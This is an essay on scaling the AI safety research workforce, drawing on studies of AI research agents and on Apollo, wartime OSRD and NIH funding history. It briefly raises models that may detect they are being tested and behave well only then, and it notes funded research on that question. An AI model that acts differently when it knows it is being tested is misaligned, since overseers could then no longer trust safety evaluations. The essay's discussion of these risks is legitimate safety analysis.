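The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early approaches, but the agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours, after small or artificial tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new approach. Both agents left more than half of their API credit unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol,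 the agent spent all its credit in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. They were also co-authors of the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The graders had spent months on their own papers, while the agents had less than a week. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had limited its research abilities. A stronger model may well produce better papers.

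Still, the contrast is informative because both teams used Claude Opus 4.8. The model could try 150 methods and keep the best when it had a reliable score. Without one, it had to decide whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. It made these decisions badly, and they depend largely on research taste.

### What employers expect

MATS's interviewees saw a similar division in late 2025, before either study. Some teams at the large AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Agents helped senior engineers much more than junior ones. A senior engineer can see that an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent what to change, whereas a junior engineer often accepts the code and somebody has to rewrite it later.

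The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. In a reply to a reader, Teichman added that the companies still want Iterators, who run experiments on an existing agenda, but admit that AI will largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years. The companies increasingly want Iterators who have "extreme research taste" or can also create agendas.

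If counted from late 2025, that period runs from late 2027 to late 2030. If Ines started MATS in January 2027 and took the full extension, she would be looking for a job in spring 2028, when demand for her skills might already be falling.

### Fewer juniors, or more judges

Fellowships may be preparing people for work that is about to disappear. Much of an Iterator's job is adjusting a known method until the results improve, and Chen's agents did that for $4 an hour. If so, mentors should take fewer fellows, choose those who already show good judgement, and spend the time they save directing agents. A fellow would have to be worth more than what the mentor could get from agents in the same 20 to 30 hours.

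The opposite conclusion is that when experiments are cheap, the scarcest people in the field are those who can judge research well. The agents in Chen's study wrote 1,601 short papers. Reading them carefully, at three hours each, would take about 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Nobody had to do this, because the best methods could be identified from their benchmark scores. But someone had to choose and check the benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues think that designing such evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. For questions with no benchmark, an expert has to read the papers. This takes time that senior researchers could otherwise spend with fellows, and the field needs more people, trained for longer, who can tell a good result from a merely plausible one.

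In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) expect people to keep the hardest judgements at first, such as whether good behaviour in a test means that a model is safe to release. Later, people might act more like a funding body that evaluates the results of its grants. This is another reason to want judges, but they may not be enough, because people are systematically bad at some of these judgements. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be those that people don't notice.

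Many agents may also make the same mistake, because they share a model and its training data. Suppose each of three safety tests has a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. The chance that all three pass it is one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but one in ten if a shared flaw makes them fail together. A judge who wrongly assumes independence would be far too confident, even if she had checked each test carefully. Human judges can share blind spots too, so recruiting them from different fields has some value.

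More capable agents alone may not remove these limits. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, an ICML position paper, argues that useful automated alignment research depends mainly on building institutional capacity. If so, organisations need people to set up and run this work as well as people to judge it.

For now, the evidence is stronger for training more judges than for giving up on newcomers. It also weakens the case for training large numbers of people mainly to run well-defined experiments. But if employers stop hiring juniors because agents are cheaper, fewer fellows will become mentors. In the growth model above, lowering the share of fellows who become mentors from 5% to 2.5% cuts growth in the number of mentors from 7% a year to 2%.

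Agents might also help people develop taste faster. If agents let Ines test ten ideas in the time one used to take, she would see more of her guesses succeed or fail. But if she accepts whatever the agents produce, as junior engineers often do with code, she may learn very little. Nobody seems to have tested which outcome is more likely.

### AI tools as mentors

AI tools can probably already do some of a mentor's work. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents send drafts to several AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. For example, an AI reviewer complained that the main personality traits in one paper looked hand-picked, and a grader then made the same complaint. One of the tools costs about $60 a review and two are free, so Ines could get comments on every draft without using her mentor's time.

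She would still need help deciding which comments mattered. The AI reviewers listed the most serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. They responded to fundamental criticism by adding caveats when they should have started again. One tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others had criticised heavily, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the stricter reviewers would have recognised a good one.

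A tool can also answer questions about broken code and suggest a first set of ideas. Relying on it to identify when a project has reached a dead end would be risky, since the agents were poor at recognising this in their own work. If such help cut the mentor time each fellow needs by a quarter, a mentor could take four fellows instead of three. In the growth model, that would raise annual growth in the number of mentors from 7% to about 10%, a useful gain but smaller than that from recruiting senior outsiders.

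A mentor's reference would be harder to automate. An AI tool could rate hundreds of fellows by comparing their drafts and logs, but employers would have little reason to trust the ratings until someone had checked them against the fellows' job performance several years later.

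## How the Apollo programme recruited 400,000 people

In May 1961 President Kennedy called for the United States to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA, the US space agency, was less than three years old. Two astronauts landed in July 1969, and the 400,000 people credited with the landing have become a standard example of how fast a technical effort can grow. About that many people worked for NASA in the mid-1960s, but almost a third of them worked on something other than human spaceflight, and only about a fifth were scientists or engineers.

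### The workforce year by year

*NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) gives the agency's estimates for June of each year. "Contractors" means employees of the companies, universities and other bodies that worked for NASA under contract.

| June | Contractors | NASA staff | Total | Scientists and engineers in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 36,500 | 10,200 | 46,700 | 10,800 |
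| 1961 | 57,500 | 17,500 | 75,000 | 18,400 |
| 1962 | 115,500 | 23,700 | 139,200 | 33,200 |
| 1963 | 218,400 | 29,900 | 248,300 | 59,200 |
| 1964 | 347,100 | 32,500 | 379,600 | 81,200 |
| 1965 | 376,700 | 34,300 | 411,000 | 86,100 |
| 1966 | 360,000 | 36,000 | 396,000 | 91,700 |
| 1967 | 272,900 | 36,200 | 309,100 | 79,300 |
| 1968 | 211,200 | 35,000 | 246,200 | 65,100 |

NASA's histories give different figures for the peak workforce. The highest June total is 411,000, in 1965, but another NASA estimate is 420,000 at the beginning of 1966. Both could be right if contractors kept hiring for a few months after June. *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* gives 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities, which adds up to 433,000, but does not date the peak precisely.

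These totals include people who worked on weather satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. In June 1965, about 69% of the workforce, or 285,000 people, worked on human spaceflight. Even that figure includes people who worked on Gemini, the two-man missions that NASA flew as practice for Apollo. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* treats the contractor totals as people working on Apollo, but 36,500 of them were already working on NASA contracts in June 1960, almost a year before Kennedy's speech.

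Industry employed 90% of the workforce in June 1965, the government 8%, and universities and non-profits just under 2%. The university share is somewhat too low because it leaves out two large academic laboratories, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The most useful comparison for AI safety is the number of scientists and engineers in human spaceflight, which was about 56,000 in 1965 and 63,000 in 1966. Many of them designed, tested or inspected hardware and would not have called themselves researchers. The rest of the workforce included machinists, technicians, clerks and builders.

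NASA's annual budget rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts the 1965 figure at 5.3% of the federal budget, which implies a total of about $98 billion, excluding trust funds such as Social Security. Including them lowers the share to about 4.4%. Over its first ten years, NASA's share was a little over 3%. Apollo had cost nearly $20 billion by 1973, close to NASA's first estimate.

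### How NASA absorbed so many people

The Apollo programme didn't have to recruit most of its workforce itself, because contractors accounted for 93% of the growth between 1960 and 1965. NASA's predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), had done most of its research in its own laboratories, but by 1962 NASA was spending about 90% of its money outside the agency. Aircraft companies such as Boeing, Grumman and North American Aviation already had factories, design offices and managers, many of them from military aircraft and missile projects. When these contractors needed more engineers, they found most of them at other companies or in their own other divisions.

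The country had plenty of engineers to draw on. At the start of 1965, NASA's work occupied about 5% of the nation's 1.57 million scientists and engineers, up from less than 1% in 1960. If AI safety took the same share of the 25,677 people who wrote papers for NeurIPS in 2025, it would have about 1,400 researchers. That would be more than double McAleese's count of technical staff but far short of 10,000.

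The number of scientists and engineers working for NASA grew by 51% a year from 1960 to 1965. At that rate, technical AI safety would grow from 604 people to 10,000 in just under seven years, or by around 2032. The growth some field-builders want has a precedent, but NASA mostly recruited people who already knew how to do the work.

Only 22% of the scientists and engineers who joined NASA in 1961–62 came straight from graduation, while 40% came from elsewhere in the federal government and 32% from industry. NASA's scientific and engineering staff grew that year from 5,800 to 8,200. If new graduates made up 22% of the increase, there were about 530 of them, or one for every 11 people already there. The true number would be a little higher, because some recruits replaced people who left. A MATS mentor with three fellows has a much heavier load, though only for a few months.

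Contracts also saved NASA's engineers from supervising most of the newcomers. In 1960 there were about two contractor scientists and engineers for each one at NASA, and in 1966 there were more than five. NASA engineers specified the work and checked the results, while company managers trained and directed the people who did it. If 100 of today's technical safety researchers could oversee contract work at the 1966 ratio, they could oversee about 540 more people. This would only work for problems that the researchers could specify in advance, and at companies with competent managers.

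One part of NASA did grow very quickly by direct hiring. The table in *Personnel Growth* starts with 45 people in October 1958 and reaches 3,345 in June 1963. It seems to cover the Space Task Group, which ran the first American human spaceflights, and the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston that grew out of it. Between December 1960 and June 1963 the number of scientists and engineers rose from 329 to 1,514, or about 84% a year. Their share of the staff fell from 78% at the start of the table to 45% at the end, as the group hired the managers and support staff that a large organisation needs. These roles are similar to the ones Kairos and Constellation think AI safety is missing.

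### Where the senior people came from

NASA opened in October 1958 with NACA's 8,000 employees. At the end of 1960, the old NACA laboratories still employed about half of NASA's staff. Their engineers knew a lot about flight but had little experience with large contracts, so many people who had run experiments had to learn to manage contractors. To get Apollo done, NASA had some of its best researchers do less of their own research. Senior safety researchers would face the same trade-off if their field grew this way.

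Another third of the staff worked at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama. NASA formed it in 1960 from the Army's rocket team under Wernher von Braun, who had earlier developed the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany. In 1962, according to *Managing Saturn*, von Braun described three decades of continuous work toward a single long-range aim, spaceflight. His team later managed the Saturn rockets that launched the Apollo missions. NASA got its most experienced rocket engineers as a working group whose leaders already knew what each member could do, and no fellowship could have produced such a team in the time available.

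The Air Force supplied managers. Major General Samuel Phillips had led the development of the Minuteman nuclear missile before he took charge of the Apollo programme. *The Program Management Concept* describes him as the central figure in getting companies, universities and NASA's own centres to work to one plan despite their different ways of working. At the end of 1966 NASA had 323 officers on loan from the armed forces, usually for three years. It borrowed them because almost nobody outside weapons projects had learned to run something so large and complicated.

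MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory designed Apollo's guidance and navigation system. This was one of the few large parts of Apollo that NASA gave to a university laboratory, and NASA again chose a group with years of closely related experience, including work on guidance for the Navy's Polaris missile.

Pay was a problem even for NASA. Between 1955 and early 1960, NASA and its predecessor, NACA, lost more than 250 experienced staff, 73 of them to three companies. Congress let the head of NASA fill 260 senior posts outside the normal civil service pay rules, and raised the limit to 425 in October 1961. NASA used these posts to recruit and keep some of the people it most needed. Government bodies such as AISI have a similar problem because they compete with AI companies for staff. Exempting a few hundred people from the usual pay rules might help more than a modest raise for everyone.

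### How the young engineers learned

The government had paid for much of their training before Apollo began. *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* describes Hank Smith, who later designed facilities at the Kennedy Space Center. He had trained as a Navy fighter pilot and served in the Korean War, and in 1959 he was finishing his degree at the University of Florida on the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education. Someone like him came to NASA as a new graduate who already had experience of dangerous technical work.

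NASA also practised on easier missions. Mercury put one man in space at a time, and Gemini crews then tested what Apollo would need. In 1965 alone, they flew five missions, including a two-week flight and the first rendezvous of two spacecraft in orbit. An engineer who joined in 1962 could therefore work on several missions from planning to splashdown before anyone tried to reach the Moon.

Controllers at Mission Control in Houston rehearsed between flights. Instructors fed false data to their consoles, simulated failures, and afterwards reviewed every decision with them. In one rehearsal shortly before the Apollo 11 landing, the instructors set off a computer alarm that the young guidance officer, Steve Bales, did not recognise. He called off the simulated landing, and the instructors told him he should have let it continue. The team then wrote instructions for every alarm the computer could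 produce. When a similar alarm went off during the real descent, a colleague checked the list and Bales let the landing go ahead.

Bales learned from a mistake within hours, without harming anyone. Simulations could give newcomers to AI safety similarly quick feedback on some kinds of research judgement. A mentor could give fellows a model with a planted flaw, let them investigate for a week, and then show them what they missed. Choosing a new research direction seems harder to rehearse, because nobody knows the right answer in advance.

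The often-quoted average age of 28 at NASA is plausible for the controllers in Mission Control during Apollo 11, to whom it usually refers, but very unlikely for the whole workforce. Among the controllers, Bales was 26, although Gene Kranz, who directed the landing, was 35. Most of the scientists and engineers NASA hired had already worked somewhere else, and some of the von Braun team had been building rockets since the 1930s. Van Nimmen and colleagues break down NASA's staff by grade, occupation and location but not by age, so the average can't be calculated from their tables. Apollo is good evidence that people in their twenties can do critical work when they have rehearsed it and older colleagues have designed the system around them, but it is poor evidence that a field can do without those older colleagues.

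### What happened after the peak

The workforce began to shrink well before anyone landed on the Moon. Between June 1965 and June 1968 it fell by 40%, from 411,000 to 246,200. Nearly all the losses were among contractors, while NASA's own staff grew slightly. The number of scientists and engineers fell by 24%, compared with 44% for other workers.

Much of the 40% fall in the workforce was intended. James Webb, who ran NASA from 1961 to 1968, expected money and staff to peak in 1965 or 1966, according to *Searching for Order*. By 1967 the companies had done much of the design and manufacturing, and Apollo was moving from development to operations. Budget cuts alone probably don't explain the fall, because NASA's appropriation fell by only 13% between 1965 and 1968.

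But political support was also weakening. *NASA Engineers and the Age of Apollo* describes how President Johnson's economic advisers persuaded him in 1965 to contain spending on space, because they were worried about inflation as the cost of the Vietnam War and his social programmes rose. Few people outside NASA wanted an equally ambitious programme to follow Apollo. By 1974 the workforce was down to 126,000, less than a third of its peak.

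NASA officials preferred that these swings in employment affect contractors rather than the civil service. This kept the agency's expertise together, but contractors' employees lost their jobs when the work shrank. The AI safety workforce could shrink similarly, though for different reasons. Coefficient Giving funds both MATS and Kairos, and if it changed its priorities, many people might have to leave the field just as they were becoming good enough to mentor. A funder who wants to expand the workforce temporarily would do well to hire people who have another profession to go back to.

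### Apollo in the AI safety debate

In the discussion of his 2025 headcount, McAleese mentioned Apollo and Newton as opposite extremes. He then listed projects that he thought were more like AI safety:

| Project | McAleese's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | about 2,000 researchers, and 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics |
| Human Genome Project | about 3,000 researchers |
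| ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | about 2,000 scientists and engineers, 5,000 people in all |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | about 3,000 researchers on site and 15,000 collaborators elsewhere |

McAleese concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. He got his workforce estimates from ChatGPT with web search, so they need checking. The Human Genome Project estimate is well supported, since the project credited more than 2,800 researchers when it published its finished sequence in 2004. The CERN estimate is misleading because most of CERN's roughly 2,600 staff are engineers, technicians and administrators, and most of the physicists who use its machines work for universities elsewhere. ITER is still under construction, so it can't yet show that 2,000 scientists and engineers are enough. The vaccine estimate leaves out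 the scientists whose decades of work on messenger RNA helped make the vaccine quick to develop.

McAleese's figure for Apollo counts factory workers and people on other NASA projects, while most of his other figures are for researchers. Counting only scientists and engineers in human spaceflight would give about 60,000 people for Apollo. That is still 20 times the size of the Human Genome Project and about 100 times his count of technical AI safety staff.

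The list shows that a useful effort can be far smaller than Apollo. But we can't infer much from it about how many people AI safety needs, because every project on it except ITER worked. A list of problems on which a few thousand people made little progress would be equally good evidence that a few thousand is too few.

One reader replied that a few thousand people might be enough, but that having too few would be much worse than having too many. They also thought the field could already be using its money and people much faster. If the possible harm is as large as many safety researchers believe, some waste is worth accepting to lower the chance of disaster. This is a good argument for spending more on computing, managers and experienced engineers, but a weaker one for spending more on novices who need a lot of mentoring, or on work that might also speed up AI development.

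### How far the analogy holds

Everyone could agree that Apollo would succeed if a man walked on the Moon and came home alive. Smaller failures were usually visible too. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA stopped crewed flights, investigated, redesigned the spacecraft, and flew a crew again 21 months later. AI safety has no goal that clear. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may have detected that it was being tested. A serious enough failure might also leave no chance to redesign anything. This is the largest difference between the two efforts, and hiring more people would not remove it.

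Apollo's engineers could also divide most of the work in advance. According to *The Program Management Concept*, more than 250 subcontractors made parts to exacting specifications. NASA usually started a project on a contract that covered the company's costs and paid a fixed fee. It offered rewards for meeting targets only once both sides knew what the company had to build. By 1966, NASA had decided that such rewards suited jobs whose cost it could estimate and that the contractor could do without a major technological breakthrough or constant technical direction.

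Those conditions are useful for deciding which safety work could grow in the same way. Running a known test for dangerous abilities on 50 models would meet all three, as would protecting a company's models from theft or building the isolated environments in which testers run AI agents. The search for a way to tell whether a model is deceiving its overseers meets none. Brooks's law applies most strongly there, because nobody yet knows how to divide the work.

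The supply of senior people is more mixed. Many experienced software testers, security engineers and machine-learning engineers could do useful safety work after learning the field's particular problems. But no industry has been working on the alignment problem for 30 years, so there is no equivalent of von Braun's team to recruit. AI companies also employ many of the best candidates and can pay them more. NASA had trouble with pay too, but the companies that employed its engineers made money by helping it reach the Moon, whereas an AI company can make more money by having an engineer work on a more capable model than on safety.

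Government money is scarcer for AI safety but could increase. Kairos's $50 million over two years is large for the field, but NASA spent more than 200 times as much per year in 1965, before adjusting for inflation. Webb spent seven years bargaining with Congress and the White House for that money, which Kennedy's speech had not guaranteed, and used Apollo contracts to build a group of supporters with a stake in the programme. A government that bought safety testing on a large scale would probably create a similar group, whose members might defend tests that bring them revenue whether or not those tests find problems.

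Kennedy's deadline was ambitious, but the government had chosen it and engineers knew it, so they could work backwards and decide what had to be ready each year. Nobody knows when AI systems will become dangerous enough to need a finished solution, and the companies building them have more influence over the date than safety researchers do. Even Apollo took four years from Kennedy's speech to reach its largest June workforce. If advanced AI is five years away, a field that expanded at the same speed would have about one year at full size before it arrived.

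Testing and security are therefore the parts of AI safety that most resemble Apollo. NASA even had something like today's outside evaluators. Webb hired General Electric to give headquarters its own technical specialists. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, the contract grew to almost a thousand people, which is more than McAleese's count of all technical AI safety researchers. More than half worked near the launch site on equipment for checking whether a spacecraft was fit to fly. Others went to NASA's centres and the companies' factories to help ensure that the hardware was good.

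Engineers did not always welcome General Electric's help. The Apollo manager in Houston warned the company, in capital letters, to do nothing without a work order approved by his office. But NASA was paying everyone, so its headquarters could settle such disputes. An outside group that tests AI models usually depends on the developer for access and can't stop a release if it finds a problem. Training a thousand more testers would do much less good without a law or contract that gives them access and requires someone to act on their results.

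## Wartime physics and the doubling of the NIH budget

NASA grew mainly by contracting with companies that already employed engineers. Twenty years earlier, the United States had expanded its military research by recruiting leading academics first and letting them bring in colleagues and students. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress nearly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, and laboratories took on many more trainees than could later find permanent research posts.

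### How Vannevar Bush enlisted the universities

In early 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, feared that the United States would enter the war with outdated weapons. He talked with Karl Compton, the president of MIT, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, about how to mobilise scientists. He also consulted Frank Jewett, who headed the National Academy of Sciences and chaired the board of Bell Labs, and Richard Tolman, dean of the graduate school at Caltech. Some of these men had worked together for years. According to the National Academies, Jewett had earlier brought Bush into the engineering division of the National Research Council, which Bush went on to chair.

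Before taking his plan to President Roosevelt, Bush won over Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest adviser, and cleared the plan with the armed forces and the government's science agencies, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 12 June 1940 he showed Roosevelt a single page with four short paragraphs, and Roosevelt approved it in about ten minutes. The imminent fall of France probably helped Bush's case.

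The new National Defense Research Committee had eight members: Bush, the four men he had consulted, the commissioner of patents, and representatives of the Army and Navy. Compton and Conant could release professors from teaching, which no fellowship programme can do. A larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), took over the committee's work in 1941. OSRD had about 1,500 staff, but it engaged tens of thousands of scientists through contracts with universities and companies. It reimbursed overheads at 50% for universities and 100% for companies, so that they could afford to lend their best people. Companies could often keep the patents on their inventions, as long as the armed forces could use the inventions for free.

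### From 30 physicists to 3,900 staff

Compton set up a committee on microwaves under Alfred Loomis, a financier with his own physics laboratory. The committee decided that radar needed a central laboratory, which opened at MIT in late 1940 with the physicist Lee DuBridge as director. Its founders called it the Radiation Laboratory to disguise what it did. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), it started with 30 physicists and had almost 3,900 people by late 1945. The Nuclear Museum's *Lee A. DuBridge* puts the staff at more than 4,000.

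The laboratory's growth from 30 to 3,900 people took seven doublings, or one about every eight months. The later figure also includes technicians, machinists and office staff, so the number of physicists grew more slowly. Even so, the laboratory grew much faster than NASA, partly because it started so small.

Louis Moose is an example of a junior scientist brought in by a senior one. He finished a degree in electrical engineering at Berkeley in 1940 and stayed for a year as a teaching assistant. His lead professor, Lauriston Marshall, recruited him to the Radiation Laboratory, where he started in May 1941. According to ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose*, he joined the group working on magnetrons, the tubes that generate microwaves for radar, and at first worked mainly with George Collins and Bob Kyhl.

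Marshall knew what Moose could do, so the laboratory had the kind of reference that AI safety employers trust most. Moose then learned by working on a real project in a small group. But one career can't show how the laboratory trained thousands of people. Many of its recruits were also experienced physicists who already knew how to do research and needed to learn about radar.

The laboratory also left most of the manufacturing to others. Its annual budget was $13 million, while the industrial contracts connected with it came to $1.5 billion. Even five years of spending at that rate would have equaled only about 4% of the value of those contracts. DuBridge (1946), in *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, gives much of the credit for wartime radar to British laboratories, the American armed forces and companies of all sizes.

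MIT's Radiation Laboratory closed on 31 December 1945, and most of its staff went back to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Many returned to defence research when MIT opened Lincoln Laboratory several years later. A field that recruits professors temporarily can therefore shrink without ending their careers, and may be able to bring some of them back.

### The Manhattan Project

People who want a crash programme usually cite the Manhattan Project. It employed about 129,000 people in mid-1944, but some 84,500 were construction workers and 40,500 operated the plants, which leaves about 3% for everyone else. Some of the plant operators had scientific training, but scientists can only have been a small share of the total. As with Apollo, total employment is a poor guide to how many researchers a hard problem needs.

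The Manhattan Project was only one of dozens of programmes that OSRD started. Gross and Sampat (2023) argue in *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects* that OSRD as a whole is a better model for some modern problems. That seems right for AI safety, which has many different problems to solve rather than a single device to build.

Bush's authority did not prevent every delay. In 1940 physicists in Britain worked out that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. The following year a British committee sent a report on the bomb to Lyman Briggs, head of the American uranium committee, which had by then been part of Bush's organisation for about a year. Briggs locked the report in his safe without telling the other members. The Americans took the result seriously only after Mark Oliphant, a physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States and pressed the case in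 person.

### The proposal to recruit academic groups

*Industrializing a small field*, an essay from 2 August 2026, argues that AI safety funders should copy Bush's approach. According to the essay, funders mostly "pull" people in by putting an application form on a website and waiting. It proposes that they instead "push" by deciding what research is missing, finding academics who work on something close to it, and asking what those academics would need to change direction. The aim is to move whole computer science groups at a time.

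The essay's example comes from verification, which means checking whether a company or country is keeping its promises about AI. Researchers in this area have adopted an idea that the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell developed years earlier, the "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat only if unlikely to get caught. The essay reports no public sign that an AI safety funder has ever offered to fund more of Aumann and Lindell's work on it.

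This approach is attractive because a professor who changes subject brings students and colleagues who already work together. Like the senior outsiders in the growth model above, the group adds to mentor capacity instead of using it up.

The claim that funders rarely recruit senior academics is only partly true. AISI's Alignment Project announced its first 60 grants in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes one grant to a team including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, well-known economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make the results of training a model more predictable. According to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), Smolin, of the Toulouse School of Economics, and Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern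 University also received a grant. According to a footnote in the essay, three cryptographers received grants, although only one of those grants was explicitly for verification.

ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* reports that a grant to three group leaders will pay five researchers to study full-time for two years whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The largest grants in the grant's funding round were £1 million, so the cost is at most £100,000 (about $134,000) per researcher per year. A MATS fellow costs a little over $200,000 a year on the estimates above, including the extension, and needs a mentor from somewhere else. The comparison is rough because the computing costs may differ.

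At the same price, 100 groups of five would cost at most £100 million for two years. They would add 500 researchers to the 604 in McAleese's count. The obstacle would be finding 100 group leaders with a good reason to change fields, and people who could judge their plans.

But these academics came through an open call, which is what the essay means by "pull". AISI invited applications from people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, and chose research areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its advisers include senior academics such as Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at Berkeley, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon. They may have encouraged colleagues to apply, which a list of grants wouldn't show. AISI's other funds have also relied on applications. Its Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to UK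 AISI's *Grants*, and its Systemic Safety Grants went to 20 projects chosen from over 300 applications.

So the essay is probably right that funders seldom approach groups directly, but wrong if it means that senior outsiders aren't coming in. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. No funder could have contacted that many institutions by telephone, and Bush's method of starting with people he knew would have missed most of them. A direct approach makes more sense for gaps that an open call has failed to fill, such as verification. A funder could also start with the 41 teams AISI shortlisted but turned down.

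### What might keep academics away

Money alone may not persuade a professor to move. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger says many academics feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. The Alignment Project can offer computing and API credits, but API credits don't give access to a model's internals.

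Publishing habits are another difficulty. Doctoral students need papers that their own discipline respects, while many safety researchers think peer review is too slow for a field that may have only a few years. A professor who moves a whole group into AI safety therefore risks the students' careers. The professor may reduce that risk by keeping nearly the same topic and describing it as safety research. Such relabeling would have been harder under OSRD, because it coordinated its projects closely and knew what the armed forces wanted.

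The risk is greater if the money may not last. When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for another round would open in the summer. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Funding this uncertain is a poor reason to ask a professor to redirect five people's work. The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is large by the field's standards. Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

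### What war and physics supplied

War gave Bush advantages that no AI safety funder has. Congress introduced conscription in September 1940, and scientists doing military research could often get a deferment. The government could keep results secret and direct scarce materials to the projects it favoured. Professors had a patriotic reason to leave their own research, and most of them expected to return when the war ended. Nobody was offering them several times their salary to undermine the war effort, whereas a machine-learning professor can earn far more by helping to build more capable AI. Gross and Sampat, in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, also warn against generalising too freely from the war.

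Vannevar Bush had to pay universities and companies generously, even with a war coming. A philanthropic funder who pays low overhead rates and expects people to join out of concern for the risk is asking more of institutions and researchers than Bush did.

Physics was also an established discipline, with professors who had been training students for decades. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says only a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. Hardly anyone in the field can have more than ten years' experience. The field could recruit from much larger disciplines, so it has plenty of potential recruits but few people who can tell them which safety problems matter.

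The radar physicists also started with a central component that was known to work, a magnetron that British scientists brought to the United States in September 1940. They could test a radar set by pointing it at an aircraft. An economist who joins AI safety has no equivalent device to improve, and it may take years to learn whether a theory of how to control AI systems is useful.

### What happened when the NIH's money stopped growing

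The NIH's large grant programme began with contracts it inherited from OSRD, which had funded medical research during the war. Its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen examined the results in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2008) and in a longer study, *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009). After allowing for the rising cost of biomedical research, they put the increase at 66%, or about 11% a year, which is half the annual growth McAleese estimates for AI safety.

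Then the growth stopped. By 2007 the NIH's spending, adjusted for consumer prices, was 6.6% lower than in 2004, and the cost of research had risen faster than consumer prices. By 2014 the NIH had at least 25% less to spend in real terms than in 2003, according to *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014).

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the damage with a model that economists use for investment in factories. The number of new researchers a field needs depends on how fast its budget is growing, not on how large the budget is. Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers and 50 leave each year:

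| Change in the budget | Posts added or cut | Leavers | New researchers hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10% | +100 | 50 | 150 |
| Stays the same | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Falls by 5% | −50 | 50 | 0 |

When growth stops, hiring falls by two thirds even though nobody has cut the budget. Graduate students who started during the boom keep finishing for several more years and compete for the 50 remaining jobs.

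American laboratories were especially vulnerable to this problem because trainees do most of the hands-on work. A professor who wins a larger grant usually hires more graduate students and postdocs (researchers with doctorates in temporary training posts). The number of postdocs rose quickly while the NIH budget was doubling, and by 2014 there were more than 40,000 in biomedical research. Only 20% of recent PhDs held academic posts.

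Universities did create jobs, but many were "soft money" positions, whose holders had to win grants to pay their own salaries. The number of academics paid by their universities stagnated. Grants covered overheads as well as salaries, and the government even let universities count interest on debt for new buildings as an overhead. During the war, generous overhead payments had encouraged universities to lend people they already employed, whereas similar payments from the NIH encouraged them to hire people without promising to keep them.

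Researchers also had to spend more time applying for grants. During the doubling, the NIH funded about 25% of applications. Between 2003 and 2006 it protected the value of each grant but cut the number of new ones by 20%, while applications kept rising. Researchers applied more often because a laboratory without a grant might have to close, and by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award. Alberts and colleagues say the share of applications the NIH could fund fell from around 30% to the low teens. Their starting figure is higher, possibly because they counted different applications, but both accounts describe a large fall. Alberts and colleagues also think the fall made applicants and reviewers more cautious, since a safe project is easier to defend than an original one.

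The extra money doesn't seem to have produced a surge of research. The number of American biomedical papers kept rising after 1999, but not much faster than before. Freeman and Van Reenen admit it is hard to know whether slower growth in spending would have produced more.

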